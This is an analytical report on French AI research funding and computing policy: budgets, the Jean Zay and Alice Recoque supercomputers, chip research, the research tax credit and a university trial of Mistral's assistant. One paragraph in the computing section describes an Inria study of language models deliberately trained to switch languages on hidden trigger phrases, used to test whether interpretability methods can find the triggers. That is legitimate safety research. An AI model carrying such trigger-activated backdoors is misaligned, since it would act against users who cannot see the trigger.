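On 10 June 2026, Lecornu wrote to ministers asking them to lower their budget requests for 2027. Two decrees cancelled part of the 2026 budget the next day. But on 16 June Lecornu announced the extra 655 million euros for AI, and franceinfo reported that he would also extend an AI chat assistant to a million public employees. He is not known to have given a breakdown of the money, so the share for research is unclear. No comment by Baptiste on the funding has been found.

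The additional 655 million euros rem, as Boero found, hard to trace in the 2027 bill, even though the government is creating a dedicated authority called ARIANE. If the money is inside France 2030, it would have to displace other projects, be spread over several years or consist partly of money the plan already had, because that plan is shrinking. Parliament gave it 4.4 billion euros for 2026, 1.1 billion below the planned ceiling, and the ceiling for 2027 is 4.0 billion.

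In October 2025 Baptiste insisted that the research sector should look for money outside the ministry's budget, from France 2030 and from Europe. That advice is weaker because France 2030 now has less money available and, as he admitted, France was winning far less European research money than its target of 17.5%.

On 23 September 2026, Baptiste announced that his ministry's budget would grow by 500 million euros in 2027, split about equally between higher education and research. The increase is about the size of an annual LPR step. News Tank's *Mesre* reports that he also promised universities no new compulsory costs like the pension increase. That would be a change from the previous year.

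The universities may get little of it. Their programme is to receive 15,786 million euros, an increase of 0.4%, and six of its nine budget lines will fall, according to News Tank's *PLF 2027*. The increase, about 63 million euros, is well below expected inflation. Much of the rest of higher education's half probably goes to students, since the government has set aside 143 million euros for one-euro meals. The research half looks more promising for laboratories, but Baptiste has not said how much of it, if any, is for AI.

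Most of the money in these disputes has no particular connection with AI:

| Funding | Amount (million euros) | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Lecornu's announcement, June 2026 | 655 | Yes, but the research share is unknown |
| AI clusters | 360 over five years | Yes |
| PEPR IA | 73 in total | Yes |
| Cifre theses, 2026 bill | 73 a year | No |
| LPR increase, first 2026 bill | 120 | No |
| Ministry's increase, 2027 bill | 500 | No |
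| France 2030, 2027 ceiling | 4,000 | Partly |

Every AI-specific sum in the table except the 655 million comes from outside the ministry's ordinary budget, and the 655 million probably does too. The ministry's own contribution to AI is harder to count because it consists mostly of salaries, doctoral contracts and buildings that AI shares with every other field. A poor LPR year can therefore hurt AI research even if AI programmes keep all their funding.

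Public Sénat reports that senators also pressed Baptiste on insecure university jobs at the Senate hearing on 17 November. He confirmed that student grants would rise with inflation and that one-euro meals for all students would continue. A year earlier, he had told deputies that a full reform of grants would cost 400 million euros and that he could not invent money he didn't have.

None of this is law yet. The National Assembly rejected the budget bill, and by 24 November Lecornu was seeking a compromise in the Senate that would not increase the deficit, as Public Sénat reported. The Senate's right and centre majority wants to save more than the government proposed (Jacquot, 2026, *« Ce PLF est suicidaire ! »*), so the ministry's extra 500 million could still shrink.

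## Public computing and relations with firms such as Mistral AI

Baptiste's ministry has a more direct role in computing than in most AI funding. It holds the state's 49% share of GENCI, the public company that buys France's research supercomputers, according to CNRS (2024). The CNRS and the CEA own 20% each, the universities 10% and Inria 1%. The money for the biggest machines still comes largely from France 2030 and the European Union. Both companies and laboratories use these machines.

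### Who can use Jean Zay

The Jean Zay supercomputer opened in 2019, a year after a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani recommended one for AI. GENCI bought it and the CNRS runs it. Public laboratories and companies registered in France can use it for free. The main conditions in GENCI's *Modalités d’accès* are that projects have scientific and technical merit and that users publish their results.

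How a team applies depends on how much computing it needs. GENCI measures this in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour on one graphics processor, the type of chip that does most AI work. Teams and doctoral students can request up to 50,000 GPU hours at any time of year. Larger requests go to scientific experts twice a year. GENCI's *Annual Report* for 2025 also describes a third route, being tested with six projects, for training large models that serve French "sovereignty". This route gives a team hundreds of thousands of GPU hours within two or three months.

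President Macron announced the latest extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer in June 2023. France 2030 paid 40 million euros for the extension, as much as the whole machine had cost until then, and another 10 million for engineers who help AI researchers use the machine. The French manufacturer Eviden supplied 1,456 Nvidia H100 processors, which raised Jean Zay's peak power from 36.85 to 125.9 petaflops, or million billion operations per second. This made it about 3.4 times as powerful for scientific simulation and 13 times as powerful for AI, which can use less precise arithmetic.

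The CNRS inaugurated the extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer on 13 May 2025, and the ministry sent its research director, Jean-Luc Moullet, to the ceremony. According to CNRS's *Jean Zay supercomputer*, the number of AI projects on the machine rose from 72 in 2019 to more than 1,400 in 2024. No statement by Baptiste about the machine has been found, although he joined a panel on quantum computing that a GENCI programme organised at VivaTech a month after the ceremony.

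### How scarce is the computing?

Everyone involved agrees that demand for public computing exceeds supply, but their estimates of the gap differ. The director of the centre that hosts the Jean Zay supercomputer says demand is two to three times supply, OECD's *Jean Zay Supercomputer Extension* (2026) gives one available hour for every four requested, and GENCI says demand is five times supply. Yet the chair of GENCI's evaluation committee reports that the vast majority of requests were met in 2025.

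Projects probably request more computing time than they need. GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l’Intelligence artificielle au service de la science* shows that projects under its AI committee received 74 million GPU hours in 2025 and used 36 million. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since allocations last a year and can run into 2026. Even so, GENCI could probably relieve some of the shortage by reclaiming unused hours sooner. It will also have to replace the parts of Jean Zay that date from 2019, and one of its shareholders describes the budget outlook for this as "highly uncertain".

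Companies ran 12% of the AI projects on GENCI's machines in 2025 and used 21% of the GPU hours. GENCI also states that companies used 70% of the hours on the new H100 processors, or about 630,000 a year. This can't be right for the whole extension, because it implies total use of about 900,000 hours, while the 1,456 processors can supply nearly 13 million a year. One company, LightOn, used 800,000 hours by itself. The 70% may cover only certain large allocations, so the 21% is a safer estimate of companies' share.

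Some of the research on these machines concerns AI safety. In 2025 GENCI, the CNRS and AI Factory France added Dalia, a small system with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors. An Inria team planned to use it to study French language models that the institute had trained to switch languages in response to certain trigger phrases. The team wanted to break down the models' internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret. Because the team already knows the triggers, it can check whether the method finds them.

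### AI Factory France and Alice Recoque

AI Factory France is mainly a service that gives laboratories, start-ups and larger companies a single place to ask for computing time, training, data and technical help. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, selected it in March 2025 as part of a network that now has 19 AI factories. GENCI leads it with Inria, and its partners include the nine AI clusters. It has 30 million euros in funding over three years.

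Baptiste and Clara Chappaz welcomed the selection in a joint statement, which the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche summarised as confirming French excellence in AI and high-performance computing. GENCI presents the project as a step towards European digital sovereignty. It also offers start-ups help through a partnership with Nvidia, which is practical but shows that Europe is still far from that sovereignty.

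The main new machine will be Alice Recoque, named after a French computer scientist who was an early specialist in AI. Eviden will build it at a CEA site for EuroHPC and a consortium of France, the Netherlands and Greece. It should exceed one exaflop (a billion billion operations per second), about eight times Jean Zay's peak. The budget is 554 million euros, including five years of operation. Installation was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with full service at the end of 2027.

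Eviden's *Liste de citations contrat Alice Recoque*, issued in November 2025, quotes Baptiste on the contract. He said the machine would let "researchers and industry" take on crucial challenges, from climate modelling to health, and called it a cornerstone of France's and Europe's digital future. He did not say how its computing time should be divided between the two groups, or between AI and other sciences.

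### Comparison with a commercial AI company

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral AI, gave deputies some useful figures on 12 May 2026, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He said that a data centre with a gigawatt of power costs 50 billion dollars over five years, and that this is roughly the size at which an AI provider operates at scale. He counted about two kilowatts for each GPU. These figures allow a rough comparison:

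| Facility | GPUs | Power (megawatts) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay extension | 1,456 | About 3 | €40 million to buy |
| Alice Recoque | Number not published | 24 added at the site | €554 million, with five years of operation |
| Commercial data centre at scale | About 500,000 | 1,000 | $50 billion over five years |

Megawatts are a crude measure, because newer chips do more work with the same power, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much. Mensch also said that Mistral needs tens of megawatts just to train its models. So at the end of 2027, France's largest public machine will have about as much power for all its users as Mistral was already using for training in 2026.

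The gap supports Baptiste's doubts about competing with the United States and China, but not his focus on energy. Mensch said that France has an average electricity surplus of nearly 9 gigawatts and that electricity makes up only about 10% of the cost of producing AI output.

Public machines can still be valuable for research, because many scientific models are small. AION-1, a model trained on Jean Zay, combines images, spectra and other measurements of the sky, and has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GENCI calls it the largest AI model ever trained in astrophysics. But laboratories that want to study the most capable general models can't train anything comparable, so they depend on the access that companies give them.

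### French chips

On 28 November 2025, Baptiste helped to launch fifteen programmes, including one on AI accelerators that is meant to end dependence on Nvidia and AMD, according to the press release from the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement. Ten days earlier, EuroHPC had announced that the Alice Recoque supercomputer would use AMD accelerators.

The programme, called CAMELIA, began in early 2026 and will last about six years. The CEA's and Inria's agencies lead it jointly, with more than 20 research teams. They plan to combine several small chips, known as chiplets, in one system, and to design the hardware, software and applications together. The software matters because a fast chip is of little use if researchers can't easily run their existing programs on it.

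Six years is reasonable for chip research, but it means CAMELIA can do nothing for Alice Recoque and probably little for the replacement of Jean Zay's oldest parts. The programme also covers design but not mass production. Bruno Bonnell said in the same press release that companies needed to add their own money to the public investment. Without an industrial partner, the programme will probably produce good research and trained engineers, but not a rival to Nvidia.

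### Baptiste's case for closer links with companies

At the Assemblée nationale hearing of February 2025, Baptiste said that France needed to link public and private research better, mainly because companies spent little on research. He said that his ministry represented both. He promised to examine every existing scheme, since some "clearly" missed their targets, and said this would naturally include the research tax credit (CIR).

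The research tax credit lets companies deduct part of their research spending from their taxes. It costs the state about 7 billion euros a year, nearly twenty times what the AI clusters will receive in five years. Fatiha Keloua Hachi, who chaired the hearing, said that it mainly benefited large companies and had not notably affected private research as a share of GDP. Her criticism is serious, but a flat share doesn't prove that the credit is useless, because companies might have spent less without it. A proper review would have to estimate how much research they would have done without the credit.

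Baptiste listed "possible changes" to the credit again when he opened the review of the research programming law in March 2025. As far as is known, he has not publicly said which changes he wants. The delay is costly because saving even 5% of the credit would free 350 million euros a year, almost the entire five-year budget of the clusters.

Baptiste told News Tank that public researchers could easily advise companies, but that doing paid research for a company alongside their laboratory work could create a conflict of interest. He called this a sticking point in AI, where some researchers would like to spend one or two days a week in a company. "No doubt we need to think about it," he said.

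This is the closest he is known to have come to discussing the loss of AI researchers to industry. Part-time work could persuade some of them to keep their public posts and would give them access to computing that no French laboratory can offer. It would also raise awkward questions about who owns their ideas and whether they can freely criticise a company that pays them. Baptiste proposed no rules on either question. Mensch argues instead that France needs large, innovative companies of its own, or its talent will go elsewhere.

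### From alliance to trial

Mistral was founded in April 2023 by three researchers who had worked for large American companies. By May 2026 it had 1,000 employees and was aiming for a billion euros in revenue. In September it raised 3 billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026).

Mistral's partnership with universities began at the Paris summit in February 2025, when fourteen institutions joined the company and EdTech France, which represents education technology companies, to develop AI tools for students, teachers and administrators. Université Paris-Saclay (2025) describes the alliance as part of the ministry's AI mission, which Frédéric Pascal and François Taddei led. Pascal also headed DATAIA, the institute through which Paris-Saclay joined.

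The alliance grew to 36 institutions, which drew up a list of 81 possible uses. On 12 June 2025 Baptiste announced three pilot projects. The subjects were student life, teaching and purchasing procedures, according to Jacquet-Malo (2025), in *Alliance Mistral AI x EdTech France x établissements d’enseignement supérieur*. Baptiste presented them as a step "before scaling up" to all of higher education. No longer statement by him on Mistral has been found. (He announced the robotics programme on the same day, but that was a separate matter.)

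The ministry ordered the work in April 2025, and the larger trial began in 2026 under the name MISTRAL ESR. Its organisers described it in May at a conference of CSIESR, an association of university IT departments. Institutions can give staff and students access to Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, or connect their own software to the Mistral Medium model.

- **Who pays:** Institutions buy shares in the service. CSIESR's *MISTRAL ESR* (2026) reports that 81 of them took up the 540 shares on offer. An average institution pays about 4,000 euros for 67 users of Le Chat and a daily allowance for its own software. That suggests around 5,400 users and 320,000 euros in total. It is unclear what period the price covers and who pays for the servers.
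- **Where the data goes:** The models run on public servers at a regional data centre in Rennes and at CINES, a national computing centre for universities. They use only six Nvidia processors in all. This keeps the processing in public hands, but it is unclear how long the centres store conversations or whether Mistral can see any of them.
- **What the organisers measured:** They tracked subscriptions and the use of the model by institutions' own software. They also planned a survey of users and an interim review in autumn 2026. No results from either have been found.

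The trial can show whether people like the service and how many processors it needs. To find out whether students learn more or staff save time, the organisers would also have to compare users with similar people who don't have it. There is no sign that they plan to do this, or to compare the service with rival assistants. The partners expected an offer for all of higher education in March 2026, but by May the organisers were talking about a possible one in 2027. They could use the extra time to run both comparisons.

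### Is the state favouring one supplier?

The university trial is worth about 0.03% of Mistral's revenue target. The company has more to gain from students and staff getting used to its products, and from other public contracts. In June 2026 the CEA renewed its own agreement for an assistant that serves its 22,000 staff (CEA, 2026). *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that in the same month David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, barred civil servants from using tools such as ChatGPT and gave them French ones instead. Baptiste did not make that decision, but it also moves public demand towards French products.

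Mensch told deputies that Europe should concentrate public demand where it already has strong companies, as the United States and China do, instead of handing out subsidies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument resembles Baptiste's case against spreading research money too thinly. Large, reliable customers also make it easier for a young company to borrow and invest.

Jacquet-Malo, who presented the pilots to universities, warned them against locking themselves into one provider's subscriptions, for financial and geopolitical reasons. The alternative was to pool their computing and run models they had acquired permanently. The 2026 trial goes some way towards this, because it uses public servers and the system in Rennes can also send requests to other models. Universities could therefore change supplier without rebuilding everything, if they keep those other models available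 and test them regularly. For now, they accept a weaker model than the best American ones in return for more control over their data.

Another worry is that Mistral may not stay French. In *Préserver Mistral AI*, the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou raised reports that Apple was considering buying it. The company's higher valuation makes a purchase more expensive but does not rule it out. Running the models on public servers would protect universities from a sudden loss of service, but not from higher prices or an end to updates.

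Mistral's political connections make open competition more important. Cédric O, who was digital minister until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). His advisory role ended a year before the university alliance, and nothing suggests that he influenced the alliance. But if the ministry proposes a national offer in 2027, it should publish the criteria and let other suppliers compete.

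### Public money and private ends

Some left-wing deputies object to the whole direction of policy. At the February 2025 hearing, Marie Mesmeur accused Baptiste of trying to make universities and research serve private interests, and Arnaud Saint-Martin asked whether he wanted to end the idea of an independent, disinterested science. Baptiste answered Mesmeur with budget figures and Saint-Martin with remarks on the CNRS's "key labs" plan, but did not directly address either charge. His opening statement had said that private investment should support innovation "benefiting everyone", but he did not explain how the state would ensure this.

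Jean Zay's rule on publication is a partial answer, and some companies go well beyond what it requires. Linagora, for example, used the machine to train Lucie, an open-source language model. LightOn built the model it trained there into a commercial platform. Mensch told deputies that 10,000 euros a year rents about half a GPU. At that rate, LightOn's 800,000 free hours were worth about 1.8 million euros. The public got something back, since staff of the Île-de-France region use the platform to summarise documents, but LightOn can also sell it to others.

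Requiring companies to publish is weaker than requiring them to share the models they have trained. Other researchers may learn a method from a paper while the valuable model stays private. GENCI could ask for more in return for its largest allocations, such as an open model or free access for public laboratories. Companies might then apply less often, but demand is so far above supply that losing a few applicants would do GENCI little harm.
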